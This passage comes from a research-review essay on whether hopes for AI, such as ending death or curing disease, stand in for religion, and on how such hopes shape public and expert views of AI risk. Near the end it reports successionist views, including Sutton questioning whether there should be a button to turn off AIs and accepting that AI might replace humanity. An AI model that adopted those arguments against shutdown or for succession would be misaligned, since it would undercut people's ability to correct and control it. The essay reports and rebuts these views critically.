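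This is the best experimental evidence that technological immortality can substitute for the religious kind. The researchers measured how strongly people defended a worldview, not how afraid they were, so the result doesn't show that the prospect of life extension made the atheists less afraid of dying. The participants also read about medicine, which most people find more familiar than superintelligence or uploading.

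### Who approves of uploading a mind?

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, studied attitudes to mind uploading, a hope closer to those of AI enthusiasts. In their study, 1,007 people recruited online read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his nerve cells one by one and copy his brain's functions onto a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated nine statements about his decision, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

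| Belief about an afterlife | People | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Unsure | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is one | 340 | 3.91 |

The pattern fits the idea that people who expect nothing after death have more reason to want a technological substitute for an afterlife. But the differences are modest. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, on average those who denied an afterlife approved only mildly and believers were close to neutral.

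People who felt that their lives mattered also approved less. The researchers measured this feeling with statements such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with approval about 0.18 lower, and the feeling explained less than 4% of the variation between people. The link was strongest among those unsure about an afterlife. One possible reason is that people who expect to leave a legacy already have symbolic immortality and feel less need for the literal kind. Another is that they see the body as part of a natural order that people shouldn't disturb.

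The study doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. It was correlational, so it doesn't establish whether changing a person's beliefs about death would change their view of uploading. The analyses were also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered them in advance, so the findings are more likely to be flukes.

The score measures moral approval of uploading, not desire for it. An atheist may think the scientist was entitled to upload himself without wanting to do the same. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that people who don't need glasses rarely condemn those who wear them, so believers' lack of need for uploading doesn't explain why they would think it wrong. Some may have seen the scientist's act as suicide, since his body dies.

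Earlier studies by the same group support the role of fear more directly, because people who were more anxious about death judged mind uploading more favourably. So did people who were familiar with science fiction, but they might approve because the idea seems less strange to them, regardless of how they feel about dying.

### Repeating the death experiments

A well-known 2010 review of 277 mortality-salience experiments found an average effect equal to a correlation of .35. With an effect that size, someone reminded of death would react more strongly than someone who was not about 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined between 643 and 825 studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They advise researchers to assume a correlation of only .18, which would lower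 the 70% to about 60%.

The statistical methods used in a review of terror management studies often gave conflicting results. Overall, the reviewers concluded that some effects are real, that they vary widely, and that many individual findings may be spurious because most studies were too small. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on the blog Replication Index, is harsher, suggesting that the review "may be the nail in the coffin" for the theory.

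A single experiment can show much less if the smaller figure, a correlation of .18, is right. Researchers who compared two groups of 30 would miss an effect of that size more than two-thirds of the time, and they would need about 120 people in each group to detect it four times out of five. The atheist experiment on life extension divided its 360 participants into four groups of about 90. Even if the promise of life extension completely cancelled the effect, an experiment of that size would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Vail and colleagues may have found a larger effect than usual, or they may have been lucky. The experiment needs to be repeated with many more people.

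Several large or careful attempts to repeat the basic finding have failed. Treger and colleagues ran five studies meant to extend the theory, not challenge it, but none reproduced the expected pattern, and the combined effect did not differ significantly from zero. Sætrevik and Sjåstad registered their plans in advance and reported a similar result in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*. Many Labs 4, in which many laboratories repeated a classic experiment on attitudes to the United States, also failed to reproduce the effect.

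A 22-laboratory project had more success with an earlier step in the theory. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) asked about 3,400 students to write about death or dental pain. Many of them then completed words with missing letters, such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced slightly more death-related words, an average of 0.17 more out of a possible six. The effect was strongest straight after the writing. Terror management researchers had generally expected it to be stronger after a delay, because they thought people would first push thoughts of death away and become defensive only when the thoughts returned. The study did not test whether anyone defended a worldview, and its result may show only that writing about a subject brings related words to mind.

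An earlier experiment with only 60 people had suggested that thinking about death strengthens non-religious people's belief in science. In *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat*, Zarzeczna and Preston (2025) proposed that the important thing was meaning rather than immortality. They suggested that death threatens people's feeling that life makes sense, and that science might restore it by making them feel "deeply connected to everything", in the words of one of their questions. They tested this on 697 secular people in Britain and the United States. Those who had written about death scored 4.61 out of 7 on finding spiritual meaning in science, compared with 4.52 for those who had written about dental pain, a difference that chance could easily produce.

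Their participants' essays suggest one reason. Only 35% of those who wrote about death described anxiety about it, and 29% said they were not afraid. Others were mainly sad about leaving people they loved. A theory that assumes everyone is terrified of death may not describe many secular people well, although its defenders would answer that much of the terror is unconscious.

Zarzeczna and Preston cite preregistered experiments that did reproduce mortality-salience effects, in a laboratory and online. Chen and colleagues recommend following the guidance of experienced researchers closely, since small changes in procedure could prevent the effect from appearing.

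### Are people who fear death more religious?

Fear of death might drive people to religion, which would make anxious people more religious. But religion might also calm them, which would make believers less anxious, and the two effects could cancel out. Jong reports on a review of 202 correlations between death anxiety and religiosity. Just over half (106) showed no significant link, while more religious people were less anxious in 60 and more anxious in 36. The average correlation was −.06, so religiosity barely predicts how much people fear death.

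Somewhat better evidence supports a curve, in which firm believers and firm unbelievers are both calmer about death than the people in between. Eight of the eleven studies that tested for this pattern found it. But it was weak in newer surveys from several countries, and many samples had too few unbelievers to test it properly.

Experience of death didn't consistently predict belief. In surveys covering six countries, people who had nearly died were no more likely to believe in an afterlife, though Americans who had lost a close relative or friend believed in one slightly more. A long-running study in New Zealand found that bereaved people became more religious over the following years, while people who had suffered equally distressing events, such as imprisonment, did not. Grief may therefore explain some cases better than fear does, such as Kurzweil's wish to bring back his father.

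Jong concludes that if fear of death motivates religion, it does so "subtly, weakly, and sporadically". The fear may still play a part in hopes for AI, but critics who say it explains those hopes can't rely on the claim that it explains religion.

### Feeling powerless and believing in progress

According to compensatory control theory, people dislike feeling that events are random, so when they can't control their own lives they look for something else that seems to be in control. They might turn to God, a strong government, or the belief that progress will one day let humanity master the things that now threaten it.

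In *Yes we can*, Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2010) tested whether people who lack control believe more in progress. In two experiments, participants read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion and then rated its author. A third study compared students on a plane, who can do little about what happens to them, with students on campus.

| Source of low control | Measure | Low control | Comparison group |
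|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an event they couldn't control | Rating of the author, 1 to 9 | 4.42 | 5.63 |
| Giving reasons why the future is uncontrollable | Rating of the author, 1 to 9 | 4.06 | 5.01 |
| Being on a flight | Belief in progress, 1 to 7 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

In the second experiment, other participants read an equally critical essay about the Dutch railways. Lack of control didn't affect how they rated its author, so it didn't simply make people dislike critics. Rutjens (2012) notes in the thesis *Start making sense* that the passengers were no more religious than the students on campus, and none of the 43 called themselves religious. For secular people, belief in progress may serve the same purpose as belief in a controlling God does for others.

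These studies were small. The first had 36 usable participants, and the third compared 25 passengers with 18 people on the ground. The passengers were not randomly selected, and students on their way to a holiday might feel more hopeful for other reasons. Rutjens argues that the passengers' lower sense of control explains why they were more hopeful, but statistically it accounted for only about a third of the difference.

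Later work on the religious version of the theory gives more reason for doubt. In the original 2008 experiment, people who recalled an event they couldn't control believed more strongly in a controlling God, but each group had only about nine people. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They published their plan in advance and worked with Aaron Kay, who had led the original study. Recalling a loss of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country.

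The replication did find that Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more in such a God, but it found no such link among the Dutch. A lasting sense of powerlessness may affect people in a way that five minutes of remembering a missed train can't. But the correlation could also arise because believers see God, rather than themselves, as directing their lives. The replication didn't test belief in progress, so it weakens Rutjens's finding only indirectly, by casting doubt on a method that both lines of research used.

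Surveys of belief in progress seem to suggest the opposite. Quartz's *To be happier, pray at the altar of progress* reports that psychologists in Cologne studied about 1,500 Dutch people and found that those who believed in scientific and technological progress felt more in control of their lives and more satisfied with them. Belief in progress may restore a sense of control, or confident people who are doing well may expect the world to do well too. The second explanation better fits a wealthy, successful AI founder.

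Belief in progress may also affect behaviour. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014) reports four experiments in which people behaved in less environmentally friendly ways after the researchers portrayed science as advancing rapidly. If people expect science to solve a problem soon, they have less reason to make sacrifices over it now.

### Learning a hope from other people

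People can also pick up a belief from those around them without any special need for it. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* (van Elk, 2022) reviews attempts to replicate findings about why people become religious. In one international study, the best predictor of belief was whether a person's parents had visibly acted on their faith, for instance by going to services. This predicted belief much better than differences in how people think.

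Similarly, a young engineer at an AI company might take AGI seriously because admired colleagues gave up safe careers to work on it, whether or not the engineer fears death. Van Elk also describes a study in which people around the world found the same obscure but profound-sounding statement more convincing when it came from a scientist than from a guru. The difference was greatest among atheists. Secular people may therefore be especially ready to accept a grand promise about the future from a scientist.

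### Religious people's views of AI

If hopes for AI fill a gap left by religion, religious people should be less enthusiastic about AI, and some evidence supports this. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two studies, the second with 411 religious Americans, in which more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. Lifshin, Helm and colleagues note in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* that religious people have usually been more negative about indefinite life extension too, as have women.

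But these findings could arise without the gap. Someone who believes in heaven may have little need for a machine that prevents death, or may think that building one would usurp God's role. *God or the Machine?* examined this aversion to "playing God" as a possible explanation, along with the belief that God created humans in his image. Of these reasons, only the lack of need would support the idea that AI replaces religion. Culture also matters, since earlier work by Laakasuo's group found that religious people approved less of mind uploading in the United States but not in Finland.

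Other research points in the opposite direction. The marketing researchers Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported in 2023 that thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI. Their eight experiments, with about 2,500 people, covered choices ranging from entertainment to dental treatment. They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small and notice how fallible humans are, which makes human advice less attractive by comparison.

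Both sets of results can be right, because thinking about God for a few minutes is different from being religious, and taking a machine's advice about a film is different from wanting it to abolish death. Karataş and Cutright's experiments also call for caution similar to that needed with mortality-salience experiments, because both rely on a brief reminder to change people's judgements.

### AGI enthusiasts themselves

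None of these studies tested whether people who hope for AGI fear death more, feel less in control or find less meaning in their lives than other people do. A few examined related questions. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, surveyed 159 people to see how their fears and their feelings about the singularity relate to their attitudes to AI. Ermut (2024), in *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, a master's thesis from Turkey, found no significant link between attitudes to AI and existential anxieties, such as worries about death and meaninglessness. However, attitudes to AI in general are a poor guide to the hopes of people who want superintelligence, because someone may like a translation app without wanting a vastly longer life.

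A proper test would compare AGI enthusiasts with people of the same age, education and profession who know as much about AI but don't share the hope. It would measure wanting AGI separately from expecting it. Fear of death might well make a person want a cure for ageing, and most of the studies above measure something like wanting or approving. Critics who accuse enthusiasts of wishful thinking make the stronger claim that this fear also makes people expect the cure to arrive. Researchers would also need to follow people over time, since joining a community that constantly talks about extinction or immortality could change how someone feels about death.

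The MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who predicted mind uploading tended to expect it at about the time they would turn seventy, soon enough to save them. Kevin Kelly generalized this into a rule that people expect a technological salvation to arrive near the end of their own lives. The idea had one rough test in 2012, when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern.

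Those predictions are old, and fear of death might still lead forecasters to choose dates that are too early, even if they don't match those dates to their own lifespans. But recent forecasts don't fit Kelly's rule well either. Hassabis is 50 and could expect to live for decades, so he wouldn't need to predict AGI within three years if he only wanted it to arrive in time to save him.

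## What the public hopes for, and how hope changes its view of AI risk

Most people who hope for something from AI are not AGI enthusiasts. They may never have heard of the singularity, and may want only a cure for a parent's dementia or an hour less paperwork. Surveys show what they hope for, and experiments give some idea of whether hope makes them worry less about AI.

### Cures come first

In late 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic's Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was chosen by 48%, and helping people with disabilities by 36%. Technological progress and making life easier in general got 23% each. If everyone had picked at random, each hope would have got about 18%, so making life easier was only slightly above chance, while curing diseases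 got nearly three times the chance level. Therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular hopes.

Many people seem to want cures for illnesses such as cancer without wanting a much longer life. Anthropic's announcement discusses six of the 17 hopes, and living longer is not one of them, so the 48% is not evidence of support for radical life extension. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about that directly in 2013, 38% said they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 56% said they wouldn't.

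Anthropic also showed the same Americans 20 possible harms, and 64% were worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism worried more people than AI "going rogue" did. The gap between the 64% and the 48% doesn't show that fear is more common than hope, because people could name only three hopes but any number of worries, and Anthropic counted even those who were "somewhat worried" as worried.

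Respondents also chose three measures they thought would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. The most common choice was holding companies legally liable for harm (47%), followed by putting safety before growth (44%). Only 27% chose slowing development down. Fewer respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used (15%) than trusted the federal government (20%) or independent experts (43%).

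Anthropic sells AI and campaigns for particular laws, and its announcement connects the results to its own policy proposals. It had an interest in finding that people want both the cures and the regulation, and it wrote the lists that respondents chose from. But YouGov did the fieldwork, and a company looking for flattering results would be unlikely to publicize the 15% figure.

### What Claude users wished for

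The same company got very different results from its own customers. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. It asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and followed up on the answers. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories.

| Main wish | Share of users |
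|---|---|
| Better, more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's great problems | 9.4% |
| Building a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

About 62% wanted better work, a business, money, free time or help running their lives. Many first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked why they wanted to be more productive, they talked about their families. For example, a worker in Colombia had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

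The 9.4% who mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease and poverty often had a personal reason too. Some had lost relatives or lived with a chronic illness, and a software engineer in Poland hoped for a cure for their daughter's neural disorder.

Part of the gap between 48% and 9.4% comes from how the questions were asked and the answers recorded. Asking what AI would do "for you" invites a personal answer, and Claude recorded only one main wish for each person. Someone who wanted free time most and a cure for cancer second would count towards the cures in the Public Record but not in the interviews. The interviews also reached only people who found Claude useful enough to keep using it and were willing to tell it their hopes. They are therefore better evidence of what users want from AI in daily life than of what the world wants from it. Still, they suggest that even among keen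 users, only about one in eleven puts the grand hopes of Hassabis and Amodei first.

### Experts hope for more

In a Pew survey published in 2025, 56% of 1,013 American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Only 17% of the 5,410 other adults surveyed agreed. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with about a quarter of the public. Both groups were most hopeful about medicine, where 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to do good. The gap was wider on jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected it to do good.

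*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 1,100 members of the public in Germany with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat.

| Average rating, from −100 to 100 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 13 | 25 |
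| Risky | 35 | 19 |
| Useful | −5 | 15 |
| Good overall | −20 | −4 |

The experts were much more confident than the public that AI would improve people's health, and much less likely to think it would destroy humanity or escape human control. They may differ from the public because they know more about AI, because their careers depend on it, or because the experts in this study were younger than the public sample and mostly men.

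Experts who judged the developments more favourably also tended to think them more likely, with a correlation of .39. This could reflect wishful thinking, or it could reflect experience, since a researcher who has seen AI work well has reason both to like it and to expect more of it. Among the public, the correlation was only .04. A survey described in PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* compared scenarios and also found little or no relationship between how likely people thought a scenario was and how beneficial or risky they thought it. Ordinary people don't seem to expect AI to do something just because they would like it to.

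### Judging risk by liking

Psychologists have found that someone who reads that AI will help to cure cancer may come to think of AI as safer, even if the article contains nothing about its dangers.

They call their explanation the affect heuristic. "Affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. People consult their general feeling about a technology instead of working out its risks and benefits separately. If they like it, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low, and if they dislike it, they do the opposite.

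In the real world, though, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, if they are related at all. Some very useful things are dangerous and others are safe, but few things are both dangerous and useless, because people ban them or stop using them.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and pesticides. Half had only about five seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely more on feeling. Their ratings of risk and benefit had an average correlation of −.45, compared with −.33 for students who could take their time. The difference was in the predicted direction but fell just short of statistical significance.

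In the other experiment, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any.

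The texts changed the intended judgement only half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and got mostly the same results.

| What people read | Judgement the text left out | Predicted change | Actual change on the 10-point scale |
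|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

In this experiment, reading about a technology's high benefits made it seem safer, which is the effect that matters for hopes about AI. Reading about its high risks made it seem less beneficial, and this effect was larger.

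Neither team showed that feelings cause the effect. A reader who learns that nuclear power is very useful might instead reason that engineers must have made it reasonably safe, or society would have given it up. Efendic and colleagues add that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". For the public's view of AI, whether the effect occurs matters more than what causes it, and neither experiment included AI.

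### Do hopeful people worry less about AI?

In Brauner and colleagues' survey, members of the German public who saw more benefit in AI also saw less risk, with a correlation of −.64. Among experts, the correlation was only −.30. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two judgements have in common, which is about 41% for the public and 9% for the experts. This difference fits the affect heuristic, since people who know a technology well have less need of a mental shortcut to judge it. But a correlation can't establish that hope reduces worry. Worry may reduce hope, or some people may be more cheerful about everything.

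Other research treats hope for AI as a possible failure to look at its dangers. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, used the phrase "pessimism aversion" in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* for people's tendency to look away from dark possibilities. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) defines AI pessimism aversion as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers, and reports a new scale that measured it in 543 people from several countries. The results overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI, so the scale may measure little more than how much someone likes AI.

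People who felt in charge of their own lives had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of that link. This resembles the finding that Dutch people who believed in progress felt more in control. Surprisingly, a general dislike of risk was almost unrelated to pessimism aversion. The study was correlational. A deeper problem is that its definition of pessimism aversion involves excessive optimism, and no questionnaire can establish whether optimism about AI is excessive, because that depends on how dangerous AI really is.

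For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and tended to agree with favourable ones. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that sociable and agreeable people were more positive about AI, while lonely and neurotic people were less so. This seems to count against the idea that people hope for AI mainly because something is missing from their lives, since we would then expect lonely people to hope most.

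Guingrich and Graziano concluded that the public is generally positive about AI, yet only about 11% of the public in Pew's survey were more excited than concerned. The samples and dates differ, but the findings are also compatible, since someone who thinks a robot takeover is absurd may still fear losing their job to AI.

Guingrich and Graziano also had some participants talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey. According to OwnYourAI, this made little difference to their overall attitudes. *First Interactions with Generative Chatbots Shape Local but Not Global Sentiments* found that trying a chatbot did make people less afraid of it, and less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but didn't change their hope about what AI could do for society. This suggests that hope and fear are not just opposite ends of one feeling.

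### Experiments with good news about AI

To test whether hope reduces concern about AI, two large studies gave some people a reason to hope and compared them with people who got none.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce buildings' energy use. Two others read that AI in every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. In each pair, one group's text cited scientists and the other's cited a news article. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

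| Question | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidise heating and cooling systems that use AI? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is thin. When they combined the two groups that read good news, the fall in support could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). Only the version citing a news article had a significant effect, lowering support by 6.0 points. That result came from a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction, and would have narrowly missed significance in a two-sided test. The one-sided test was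 legitimate because they had announced their predictions in advance, but the result needs repeating.

Even if the fall of 4.2 points is real, it is small. People who read nothing averaged about 42 on the question about stricter rules, so good news would have left them at about 37, still clearly in favour. The good news had a much larger effect on what people wanted to buy and subsidise than on their support for stricter rules. It made them 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot, though the text was about buildings.

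The study also asked only about environmental rules. Someone who learns that AI saves energy has a direct reason to think such rules are less urgent, even if the affect heuristic plays no part. A better test would measure whether news that AI had found a cancer cure makes people less worried about losing control of AI.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came closer to that test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also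 rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably lower their concern about immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that people can hold different fears about AI at once, but not how much good news reduces those fears. Their article charts how people who read about AI's benefits rated its risks, without stating how far those headlines changed the ratings. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the effect.

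### Hope beside concern

On present evidence, hope reduces the public's concern about AI a little at most, and the two usually coexist. The heaviest users in the Public Record, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home, worried less than other people about every harm on Anthropic's list. They also trusted AI companies more and were much less inclined to want AI slowed or stopped. Enthusiasm may have made them calmer, or calm people may have been quicker to take up AI. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents, and they largely agreed with everyone else about where it should act.

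One reason may be that people expect AI to benefit them and harm others. Clearer Thinking found that 43% of people were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. For example, a lawyer who saves two hours a day by using AI can also want rules that protect clerks who lose their jobs to it.

Hoping for a benefit from AI can also lead people to worry about a related harm. Claude users who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic found a weaker link between hopes and fears about learning, decision-making, time-saving and money. The questions encouraged this to some extent, because the interviewer asked people about their hopes and then about ways AI could develop that would go against those hopes. But the order of the questions alone wouldn't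 explain why the link varied so much between subjects. It was weakest for money, where those who hoped to gain were more often different people from those who feared losing their jobs.

People who see risks in a technology don't always oppose it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. As expected, people who thought AI was beneficial were more willing to support those uses. But so were people who thought it was risky, perhaps because they thought their country would need such weapons if its enemies had them. This suggests that not everyone judges AI by a single feeling, since that would have made the people who saw more risk less supportive.

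Concern about AI is widespread, but it may not be strong enough to affect how people vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that most people favour strict regulation of AI but rank it low among public issues. The study tested different warnings on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did most to make them want to act, and those about existential risk did least. A politician who ignores the danger of extinction may therefore lose few votes, even among people who have no great hopes for AI.

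## How these hopes shape AI researchers, companies and their critics

Many people who build AI or campaign against it hope for far more from it than the public does, but they disagree about policy. Some who want superintelligence to end death would build it as fast as possible, while others with the same hope want governments to forbid it for the foreseeable future.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

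Eliezer Yudkowsky has held both positions. At 17, he sent an email list a message titled *Sites* (1996), which advertised an essay containing the interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

In late 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped arguing for pressing on with AI despite the risk of a basic mistake. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls that he had already known an AI would need careful design to be safe, but failure had never felt real to him. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that people can die in car crashes but doesn't wear a seat belt. When he looked back at the designs he had proposed in 1997, he concluded that they would have been fatal if they had worked at all, and he decided to stop until he knew what he was doing.

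Yudkowsky has lost his confidence but still hopes for superintelligence. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, he and Soares call themselves ardent fans of most technology and say that humanity should build superintelligence "someday". They want people to understand it much better first, because they expect no second chance.

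Yudkowsky's politics changed more slowly. In his interview with Horgan, he doubted that any law could delay AI for long. But by 2023 he was calling in TIME for an international shutdown of large AI training runs, and he said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. In a 2025 profile for The New York Times, a reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

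Yudkowsky's younger brother died in 2004, aged 19. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that he wondered how atheists could accept such a loss without any hope of ending death. Kurzweil also lost someone he loved, but he welcomes the singularity that Yudkowsky wants to prevent for now.

### Delay as murder

The investor Marc Andreessen draws the opposite conclusion from the same hope. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 states that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Pancreatic cancer, for example, kills nearly half a million people a year. If AI could cure it in 2030 and regulation delayed the cure until 2032, Andreessen would blame the regulators for almost a million deaths.

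Delay can also save lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, held up the approval of thalidomide to ask for more safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies, mostly in other countries. Andreessen's argument therefore holds only if AI is safe as well as useful. A few months earlier, he had argued that AI is safe because it is only mathematics and code and has no will to kill anyone. Bostrom also starts from the number of people who die each day, but he includes a risk of extinction and often finds that waiting several years would be best. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both want the diseases cured and disagree mainly about how large that risk is.

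Andreessen's manifesto drew on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and whose name parodies effective altruism. Its best-known writer, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that the universe favours structures that capture and use more energy. Intelligence is very good at this, so he thought people should help it grow. But a natural process that uses a lot of energy, such as a forest fire, isn't necessarily good.

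Both men stand to gain from faster AI development, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and Verdon founded a company that designs AI chips. Their financial interests are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but they don't affect the strength of the thalidomide objection.

### People who would accept a successor

Verdon's movement also declared that it had no particular loyalty to biological life. Successionists go further and think AI should replace humanity if it becomes good enough. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor". When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

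The most eminent successionist is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and reward. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he thinks succession is inevitable and people should not resist it. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him comparing AIs to children and asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

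Old age is also inevitable at present, but most AI enthusiasts don't think it is wrong to resist it. Sutton's comparison with children is stronger, because a conscious machine might deserve more than a life of service. But parents restrain a child who attacks people, and they don't expect their children to kill them.

Another argument for succession comes from utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as possible, whoever feels it. Happy machines might one day outnumber people by billions to one, so on this view their happiness could outweigh the loss of humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for such a future. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to fill the universe with happy minds. If they are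 right, human extinction would probably not produce the happiness that was meant to justify it. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed would object even if the machines were happy.

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism" hides how many other people in Silicon Valley also want posthumans to take over from biological humans. These people want to become the posthumans themselves, for instance by uploading their minds. Uploading might let a person escape death, but being replaced by a successor would not. Fear of one's own death therefore doesn't explain successionism well, except perhaps in people who would be content to leave a cosmic legacy.

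*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) offers another explanation. People who love AI's progress but recognise its dangers can resolve this painful conflict by deciding that it would be heroic or desirable for AI to replace humans. This may explain some recent converts. It fits Moravec less well, because he welcomed robot heirs in the 1980s, when few people thought AI was dangerous.

After moving to San Francisco, the writer Ruxandra Teslo found few successionists. She found much more support for "handover", in which people survive but let a benevolent AI decide the future (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). One employee of a large AI company told her that handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see any other once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying.

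### What researchers tell surveys

AI researchers as a whole are hopeful but uneasy. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

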